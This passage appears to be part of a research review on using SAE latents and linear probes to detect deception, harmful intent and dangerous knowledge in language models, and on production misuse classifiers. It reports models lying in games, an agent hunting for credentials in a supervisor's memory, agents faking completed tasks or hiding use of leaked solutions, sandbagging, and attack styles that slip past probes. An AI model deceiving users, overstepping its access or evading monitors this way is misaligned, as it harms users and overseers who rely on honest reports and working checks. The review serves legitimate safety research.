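Deception has no marker as definite as a name for a neuron to detect, and attempts to control it through single latents have been less successful.

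In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model an invented record of earlier rounds, told it that it was the secret leader, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nothing enforced them. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

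They then looked at latents with labels related to deception in one of Google's Gemma models. A latent for secrecy fired reliably during the lies. Most of the others, including those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", did not fire during the lies or on selected examples in which a simulated trader acts on inside information.

In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the team tried to stop the lies by steering more than 100 latents related to deception. In a version of the game about snails and slugs, the model, secretly the leader of the slugs, kept saying "I am a Snail" even when the team turned the latents down as far as they would go. Turning them up did not stop it either. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when the team turned down a latent for them.

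The comparison with bananas shows that the steering tool worked, but keeping a model from mentioning bananas is easier than keeping it from lying, because it only requires making a few words less likely. A lie such as "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception, and the model can produce it by working out which answer would win. If the latents in Llama were as inactive during the lies as those in Gemma, there was also little activity for steering to reduce.

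The latents' failure to activate when the model lied is therefore stronger evidence against using them as a monitor than the failed steering is. Steering could fail even with a latent that detects every lie, because the latent might not cause the lies. The failure to activate still leaves some room for doubt. Players expect each other to lie in such a game, so the model may represent its answer as a move and not as a deception. A latent that stayed inactive during bluffs could still activate when a model misled a user who trusted it.

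The team had more success when they analyzed all the latents together. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the cases where it made the trade with those where it refused. The two groups looked clearly different in plots of latent activity. But the latents that differed most had labels that describe the subject matter, such as "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues regard their findings as preliminary.

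#### Removing latents and training the model again

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, asked whether a model could recover deception after researchers removed the latents for it. The model was DistilGPT-2, which at 82 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Deception here meant giving a false statement when a prompt asked for one. Kapelko trained SAEs on activations from 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements and gave each latent a score:

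$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{highest activity on false statements}}{\text{average activity on true statements}}$$

In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the latents with the highest scores, then trained the model for five rounds on false statements alone. The deception score fell after every removal but recovered during the training that followed, with no lasting decline after ten cycles. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

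Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its other abilities. The experiment only weakly supports this. Training a model only on false statements teaches it to produce them, so we would expect some recovery regardless of where the ability had been stored. Most of the rise in perplexity also came during this training, which could have harmed the model's general language ability even without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that removing random latents for comparison would have strengthened the evidence.

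The score is also a problem because it compares a latent's highest activity on false statements with its average activity on true ones. Suppose a latent unrelated to truth has an activity of 10 on one statement in 100, whether true or false, and 0 on the rest. Its maximum on the false statements is 10 and its average on the true ones is 0.1, so it scores 100. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent is specific to deception, and a recovery in the score doesn't show that the model became better at lying.

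The design is still a useful starting point for testing an all-clear. Researchers could hold a candidate unit at zero in a capable model and try hard to get the model to deceive, using new tasks, new prompts and further training that rewards deception. They would need to measure lying directly and repeat the procedure with random units. One reliable method of deceiving without the unit would refute the all-clear. Finding none would support the all-clear only for the methods they had tried.

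### Risky code and refusal

Experiments on Claude Mythos Preview show that a latent can fire at the right moment and still be a confusing control. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired at intervals and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory.

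Anthropic reran the session from this point with the latent's direction turned up or down. Strong amplification sharply reduced the search for credentials, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Turning the latent down also reduced the search, because the model never considered reading the memory and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became the usual response only at higher strengths.

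Anthropic's explanation is that such latents represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness. Slight amplification brings the act to mind, and strong amplification triggers refusal. A simple product captures the idea:

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{consider}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{consider})\bigr)$$

In a hypothetical example, a model normally considers a risky act 60% of the time and refuses in 10% of those cases, so it carries out the act 54% of the time. With the latent turned down, it considers the act 10% of the time and never refuses, so it carries out the act 10% of the time. With the latent turned far up, it considers the act 95% of the time but refuses in 90% of those cases, so it carries out the act 9.5% of the time. Both interventions reduce the act by about the same amount. Yet in its normal state, the model carries out the act in 90% of the cases where it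 considers it, so a latent that fired whenever the model considered the act would make a good alarm.

To support this explanation, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was small, with a cosine of 0.13 (1 means the same direction). The refusals are better evidence for the explanation.

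Conversely, a representation can reliably affect behaviour but make a poor alarm. Anthropic had an earlier version of the model resume sessions from just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the reverse effect. In unsteered sessions, positive emotions were also somewhat more active on average before a destructive action than before a pause to think. But an alarm that went off whenever a model seemed relaxed would presumably also go off during a lot of harmless work.

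### Reading a latent and writing with it

A steering experiment can fail even when the latent is a good detector. The latent may be a by-product of the behaviour, other units may compensate for the change, or two effects may cancel out. The researchers may also have changed the latent too little, or so much that the model became incoherent. *The Secret Agenda* reports that some interventions on latents for the model's identity produced repetitive nonsense.

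The encoder weights that determine when an SAE latent fires can differ from the latent's decoder direction. Researchers who steer by adding that direction to the model's activations use only the decoder, so even successful steering does not test the encoder weights that a monitor relies on.

Steering cannot reveal gaps in a latent's firing, such as those that absorption produces. If a latent's encoder weights were replaced so that it never fired, it would be useless as a monitor, but adding its direction to the activations would change the model's behaviour exactly as before. If amplifying a "deception" latent makes a model lie, its direction influences lying, but researchers still have to measure how often the latent fires when the model lies without steering.

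## Detecting dangerous knowledge and harmful intent

A hazardous subject is a topic of conversation rather than something a model does, like deception, so it more closely resembles the people and places that concept cells respond to. The Shrek cell fired for a name and for a pronoun, whatever the sentence said about Shrek. Firing regardless of context is a problem in a deception monitor, but it can be useful when a developer wants to send every conversation about dangerous pathogens to a stricter check, because the monitor only has to fire when the subject comes up. OpenAI has used a filter like this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first tier of OpenAI's system is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content relates to biology. Such a filter can't be used to decide which requests to refuse, because most people who ask about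 pathogens mean no harm.

### Topic, intent and knowledge

The topic of a conversation, the user's intent and the model's use of dangerous knowledge can each be present without the others.

| Conversation | Hazardous topic | Harmful intent | Dangerous knowledge in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks how plague spread through medieval Europe | Yes | No | No |
| A vaccine developer asks for help growing a virus | Yes | No | Yes |
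| A would-be poisoner asks a model that knows too little to help | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attacker disguises a dangerous request as a riddle, and the model answers it | Not in the wording | Yes | Yes |

Intent is the hardest of these to detect because it is in the user's mind. If a teacher and a poisoner send the same prompt in the same context, the model's activations while reading it are the same, so no unit or probe can tell the two people apart. At best, a monitor can detect the intent expressed in the text. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, explicitly targets the expressed request rather than the user's hidden intent or verified permission to do the work.

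A model's knowledge is stored in its weights even when nobody is asking about it, so an inactive unit is not evidence that the model lacks that knowledge. An active unit may mean only that the model has detected the subject. Developers measure a model's knowledge by testing it, and a monitor meant to catch dangerous knowledge in use has to follow the answer as the model writes it.

### Latents as classifiers for bioweapons prompts

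In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether SAE latents could help recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They described the work as preliminary and asked readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Researchers trained a classifier on synthetic prompts to detect bioweapons content using the whole collection of latents rather than a single bioweapons latent, with a penalty that discouraged it from using many of them. They compared it with a linear probe on the raw activations of the same middle layer. On synthetic test prompts, the latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better, provided the classifier used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On a set of human-written prompts, the raw activations had a slight advantage in Claude 3 Sonnet,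 the larger of the two models tested.

The latents outperformed the raw activations most clearly on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. The SAE's training data in this test was 90% biology, so an ordinary SAE might not do as well. In another test, a classifier that used only the part of the activations the SAE had failed to reconstruct did about as well as one that used the latents, so the relevant information was not confined to the latents.

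The most useful result was the discovery of a flaw in the synthetic training data. Instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings, happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts, so the classifier treated a latent that fired on such instructions as strong evidence of harmlessness. The researchers made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting request to each version. Both classifiers now rated almost all of the 900 prompts harmless. The probe on raw activations had learned the same false clue, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the probe's weights.

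### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a stricter comparison in 2025 to test whether latents help a classifier recognise harmful intent in prompts unlike its training examples. They expected latents to help because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

The researchers used 4,046 training prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to drop its safeguards, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful prompts harmless while leaving the original text intact, for instance by asking only how many words it contained, or by putting it in a numbered list and telling the model to ignore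 that item. A monitor that only recognises harmful material would wrongly flag these altered prompts.

The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections, including one of prompts that sound toxic but aren't. They also included new jailbreaks and new harmless changes, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The best single latent was much worse and did not separate even the training prompts well. Classifiers that combined about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

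To test whether the SAE itself was losing information, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. With the original SAE, this lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, from 0.999 to 0.951. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are both normally distributed with the same spread, the larger drop means that a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch 23% of harmful prompts instead of 90%.

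The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would not contain a latent for it, or the concept may exist and the SAE may have failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, and did not want to extrapolate to every case of unfamiliar data. They stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs, but say they would not have done so because of the probing result alone, and that negative results from other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge also influenced the decision.

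The comparison also slightly favoured the probes, because inspecting the latents had led the team to fix flaws in the training data before the final comparison. For example, one of the latents that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. If the team hadn't fixed these flaws, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

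### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Because a single task might happen to suit probes, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested whether adding classifiers built on SAE latents to five standard kinds of classifier improves results. For each data set, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

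With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier came out as the choice for 14 of the 113 data sets, and having it available slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the task harder in ways that might favour latents:

- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Monitors for rare behaviour usually have to learn from very few positives.
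- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the test prompts, for example by translating them.

Latents gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

A latent that detects a concept well in English can miss it in another language. One latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations of them, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents worked better than raw activations on translated text, but their classifier could use many latents from an SAE specialised in biology. Anyone who picks a single pathogen latent from English examples would need to test it separately in other languages.

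Kantamneni and colleagues also suggest why the Anthropic team had seen a small advantage for latents. When they let the SAE classifiers use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, as the Anthropic team had, the share of data sets on which these classifiers outperformed the competing probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But those probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a probe that also combined information across the prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

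Their study covers two models and the SAEs then available for them, and they treat probing as only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. The study still directly tests the sixth premise, that a unit detects its concept better than a simpler read-out does, and the premise failed for most of these concepts.

### Discovery and detection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test what SAEs are for. It tested whether a classifier limited to a few SAE concepts generalises better than an ordinary probe. He thought there had been little reason to expect this, even if the SAE split a model's activations perfectly into meaningful concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that developers need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do this and SAEs can't.

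SAEs did better at finding patterns nobody had thought to label, such as the question marks and the academic formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find such patterns. One latent separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 mainly by responding to punctuation, because the AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop. Another fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known data set had marked as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences from that set, the majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them.

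These discoveries did not strictly require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaws with an ordinary probe by looking at the text it scored highest. But a probe combines everything useful for the task into one direction, whereas an SAE splits it into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. In the Anthropic test, the researchers found formatting requests through a latent and other phrases, mostly expressions of thanks, through the raw activations. The formatting requests fooled the classifiers far more often.

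Marks sees the most value in cases where no labelled data can separate two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model that tells people what it believes gives the same answers as one that tells them what they already believe, whenever the two beliefs agree. If developers cannot collect cases where the beliefs differ, they cannot train a probe to tell the models apart, but they might recognise the difference from the latents involved. Marks and colleagues had used latents to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's professions, without any data that isolated gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well there. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often lack the data they need if they put as much effort into making it as into interpretability.

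To build a monitor, researchers can first use latents to find a suspicious pattern or a flaw in their examples, then collect labelled cases and train a probe on them. A latent's success at the first step is not evidence that it would work well as the permanent detector.

### Suppressing knowledge through latents

If dangerous knowledge sat in a few latents, developers could remove it by switching them off. In a 2024 experiment cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to bioweapons by pinning related latents, or holding each one at a fixed value whatever the input. This worked less well than existing ways of making a model forget. Smith and colleagues count this among the results that lowered their hopes for SAEs.

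Latents have done better with simpler targets. In another experiment that Kantamneni and colleagues cite, ablating latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact code for describing patterns in text, when labelled examples were scarce. Regular expressions have a distinctive look, whereas knowledge of a dangerous procedure overlaps with ordinary biology and chemistry. Suppressing everything related to the procedure is therefore likely to damage harmless answers, while suppressing only the most obvious latents may leave much of the dangerous knowledge available.

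The negative result does not prove that the knowledge is spread widely, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong latents or values, or the SAE may have lacked the right latents. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because a pathogen latent might only select the subject, as the Obama neuron seems to select the person. If a question described the pathogen without naming it, the model might then retrieve the same facts without using that latent.

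Pinning also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it blocks access to knowledge without erasing it. Researchers would have to pin a few latents and then ask about the subject with different wording and in other languages to find out how much access depends on those latents. They would also have to check that the model could still answer related medical questions. The experiments so far give an overseer no reason to rule out that a model is using its knowledge of pathogens when no pathogen latent is active.

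### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Developers have meanwhile used probes in safety monitoring. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, guided by written rules about what to allow. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe that reads the protected model's activations as it generates text. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block it.

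The probe uses activations from every layer, since using fewer made it easier to fool. Its training averages scores over 16 tokens so that the probe doesn't flag a whole answer because of one odd word. The training also lets the probe treat the harmless beginning of an answer as harmless even if the answer later becomes dangerous.

Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so needed to run a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

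The full system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a language model on every exchange.

The 0.05% includes every refusal, right or wrong. At most 0.05% of traffic was therefore wrongly refused, but the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes. If 50 of the million queries were harmful and the system caught them all, 450 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

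Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness in some 198,000 attempts. A two-stage version without the probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. The rate is lower with the probe, but at the older version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one serious weakness or none about 48% of the time. The evidence that the probe saves money is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the system harder to defeat.

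Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the external models' scores than the external models' scores agreed with each other. Combining the two kinds of classifier could therefore catch some attacks that one kind alone would miss. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external models did, which is acceptable in a first stage that only sends requests for closer review. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag possible misuse of Claude for cyberattacks in real time.

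### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes Google has deployed against cyberattack requests. The paper compares a simple linear probe, a more elaborate one selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompt and classified it.

| Type of prompt | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
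|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
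| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short harmful passage still produces a high score.

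Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, false alarms. If a harmless prompt contained 900,000 runs of tokens, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 59% of such prompts. One design that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. When the researchers sent the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. To protect ordinary users, they had set the thresholds by weighting false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

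These probes are small neural networks with several components, so they are quite unlike a single concept-selective unit. They process only the user's side of the conversation, so they can't detect whether the model went on to provide anything dangerous. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Harmless requests about harmful things

The selected probe flagged security questions that resemble attacks about ten times as often as it flagged ordinary prompts. One of those security questions is a history question about how attackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Gemini 2.5 Flash did even worse on this group, so the difficulty is not limited to probes.

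*The Entanglement Wall* examined this with 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same material. The harmful request in each pair can score higher than its partner even when the two groups' scores overlap. Suppose a probe gives the harmful request a 3 and the legitimate one a 2 in a pair about phishing, and a 6 and a 5 in a pair about malware. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful phishing request also blocks the legitimate malware request, because the subject contributes so much to the score.

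*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent data set. The probes kept similar AUROCs on later versions of a model, even though training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold that worked on one data set did not work on another, so a developer has to reset it using their own traffic.

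*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors also break probes for malicious intent that had an AUROC of 0.998 on clean prompts like those used in training. The near-perfect score in the DeepMind comparison therefore doesn't show how well a probe would work on the messages real users send. Monitoring can also use a model's refusals, which take little compute to detect and indicate that the model has recognised a harmful request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that internal monitors have no advantage over the model's behaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

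When intent is hard to detect and a mistake could be catastrophic, a developer can block the topic. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. In August it retrained its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now reach Fable 5, but virology and toxicology questions are still often diverted because legitimate research in these fields, such as growing a pathogen for a live vaccine, can require the same steps as an attack.

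Anthropic's safety classifiers can interrupt legitimate work such as analysing malware, so the company lets security specialists apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access with fewer blocks. It runs a similar programme for life scientists. Checking who the user is provides evidence from outside the conversation, which can distinguish between two people who type the same prompt. Reading the model's activations cannot do this.

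## Detecting deception

A question about pathogens can be recognised by its subject, but deception can occur on any subject. "The tests passed" can be a lie or an honest report, depending on what the model saw when it ran the tests. A model can also mislead someone without writing anything false. Unlike a monitor for pathogens, a monitor for deception therefore depends on the assumption that the different ways of misleading people have something in common inside the model.

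### What counts as deception

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping, music and payments, and put them under pressure, for example with a message from a supposed authority or a file that would not open. In one task, the model had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user it could not read the attachment. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The dishonest run scored higher on task completion than the honest one.

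Zhang and colleagues sort misleading reports into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Data sets on deception often also include role-play and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

| Behaviour | Example | What matters for calling it deception |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Reporting that it deleted the emails when it deleted none | The claim contradicts what the model had observed |
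| Concealment | Listing the songs it added to a playlist but not the removals it skipped | A report that looks complete omits something important the model knew |
| Equivocation | Describing a failed payment as "in progress" | Evasive wording hides a problem the model knew about |
| Role-play | Speaking as a spy who denies being one | The claim is false, but it misleads nobody who knows it is a performance |
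| Sandbagging | Failing a test of dangerous skills on purpose | Each answer looks like an honest mistake, and only the model's real ability shows otherwise |

A false claim appears at a specific point in the text, where a monitor might detect a conflict between the words and what the model represents as true. An omission has no such point, so a monitor would have to detect that the model represents a fact as relevant and is leaving it out.

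Another language model judged the share of deceptive runs, which ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all nine models, 343 of the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed type were falsification, 69 were concealment and two were equivocation. The judge may have missed some omissions, because contradictions are easier to find. Concealment can be very common in other settings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

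### Whether one probe can cover them all

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes built from pairs of instructions. They gave Gemma 2 9B two copies of a simple factual statement, presented as if the model had written it. The system prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other. The probe had to tell the copies apart without using the last five tokens, which usually settle whether the statement is true, so it had to rely on the effect of the instruction.

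They trained 2,000 of these probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They then tested probes on ten data sets of deceptive behaviour. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each data set raised it to 0.797.

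The gains varied by data set. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on a data set where models contradict facts they know because someone pressures them. Instructions about concealment helped most with sandbagging, raising the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. The standard probe already scored 0.984 when the prompt told the model to convince someone of a falsehood.

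The figure of 0.797 is too high because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe by its score on the same data. If 23 probes were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error of 0.02, the best would score about 0.04 above average by chance. That effect is too small to explain the jump from 0.374 to 0.697. In further tests on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the standard one.

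Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception matter most and use a probe matched to each. Developers who do not know what to expect could run many probes at once, but the false alarms would add up, as they would with many latents.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found similar gaps in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model. The table shows how well a general linear probe, applied to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, detected four kinds of lie. The last column gives results for probes trained on examples from the same data set.

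| What the model lies about | AUROC, general probe | AUROC, probe trained on that kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for instance whether it is human, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

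The specialised probes also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had just been deceptive. Even so, their results show that the activations contained usable information about all four kinds of lie. On the last kind, the general probe did worse than chance, rating an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time.

These failures might mean that the model has no shared representation of deception, or that it has one and the probes learned something else. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on two data sets about insider trading and one about sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on reports in which a simulated trader may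 hide its use of inside information.

They then broke the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and retrained the probe on only a few of them. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports with about 15 well-chosen components, and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The training labels still came only from role-play, so role-play and sandbagging must share some structure that separates honest from deceptive answers.

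Finding those components required labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer may not have. Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model describe what each component seemed to represent and keep the 19 that sounded most general. This raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred.

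### Truth and the prescribed answer

Jayabahu's secret-bit game, in which the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, has four possible cases.

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on conversations with the ally (the first two rows) gets the same weights whether the researcher wants to measure the true bit or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More conversations with the ally would not help, and neither would perfect accuracy on new ones. Training examples that never separate the truth from the prescribed answer are no evidence that the probe measures truth.

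In the last two rows, swapping one label for the other turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so for the same probe

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The probe that earlier scored 0.006 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Not every such probe follows the prescribed answer, however. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The training data were compatible with a probe that follows either the truth or the prescribed answer.

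Training on both kinds of conversation removes this ambiguity. The probe that scored 1.000 was trained this way, but it also had about twice as many examples, which may have contributed to its score. To check whether such a probe was merely detecting a copy of the bit left over from the prompt, Jayabahu used a second version of the game, in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. In one Gemma model, a newly trained probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was probably detecting a result that the model had computed.

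A probe trained on stated bits did not reliably work on computed ones, and on one model its AUROC fell to 0.282. Separating truth from the prescribed answer therefore removes one ambiguity but leaves others, such as whether the probe measures truth in general or only what the prompt says.

Instruction-pair probes have a related problem, because their training labels record whether the model was under an instruction to deceive, not whether it lied. Suppose the model lies in a share $d_h$ of cases under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of each, the instruction and the behaviour agree in a share

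$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-d_h)+d_d\bigr]$$

of cases. If the model lies 2% of the time under the first and 98% under the second, they agree in 98% of cases, and only the other 2% can show which of them the probe detects. Jayabahu looked at models that sometimes disobeyed an instruction to lie and asked whether instruction-pair probes could tell the lies from the refusals to lie. Only two of the five tests had enough examples of both, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080.

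SAE latents are trained without labels, but the names researchers give them can still be ambiguous. If researchers pick a latent because it is more active on deceptive text than on honest text, and all the deceptive text follows an instruction to lie, they cannot tell whether the latent responds to lying or to the instruction. To find out, they need cases in which the model lies without an instruction or stays honest despite one, and such cases are scarce.

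### A few latents or many activations

The evidence so far gives little support for using single latents to detect deception. In the secret-leader game, most latents labeled as related to deception stayed inactive while the model lied, and in the comparison on harmful intent, the best single latent did much worse than a linear probe. A classifier that combines many latents could still do better, since an SAE is supposed to separate concepts that overlap in the raw activations.

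Moustafa and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations and on the latents that public SAEs computed from them, then tested both kinds of classifier on several kinds of lie. They had expected the latents to isolate the signs of deception more cleanly, but the classifiers performed similarly.

That result suggests the SAE preserved about as much usable information as the raw activations contained, so latents may still be useful for detection. But it gives a developer no reason to train and run an SAE just to build a deception detector. It also compares classifiers that read many values at once, so it provides no evidence that a single latent is reliable.

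More elaborate classifiers did not solve the problem either. On the Mistral model, Moustafa and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes with probes that could use interactions between activations and probes that separated truth from grammatical negation. Averaged over four kinds of lie and two layers, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Performance depended substantially on the kinds of lie in the training data, which suggests that the shortage of varied examples was a bigger obstacle than the type of classifier.

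### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected far more varied examples. Their data set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They also narrowed the target to *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. This definition excludes misleading but true statements, and therefore most concealment and equivocation.

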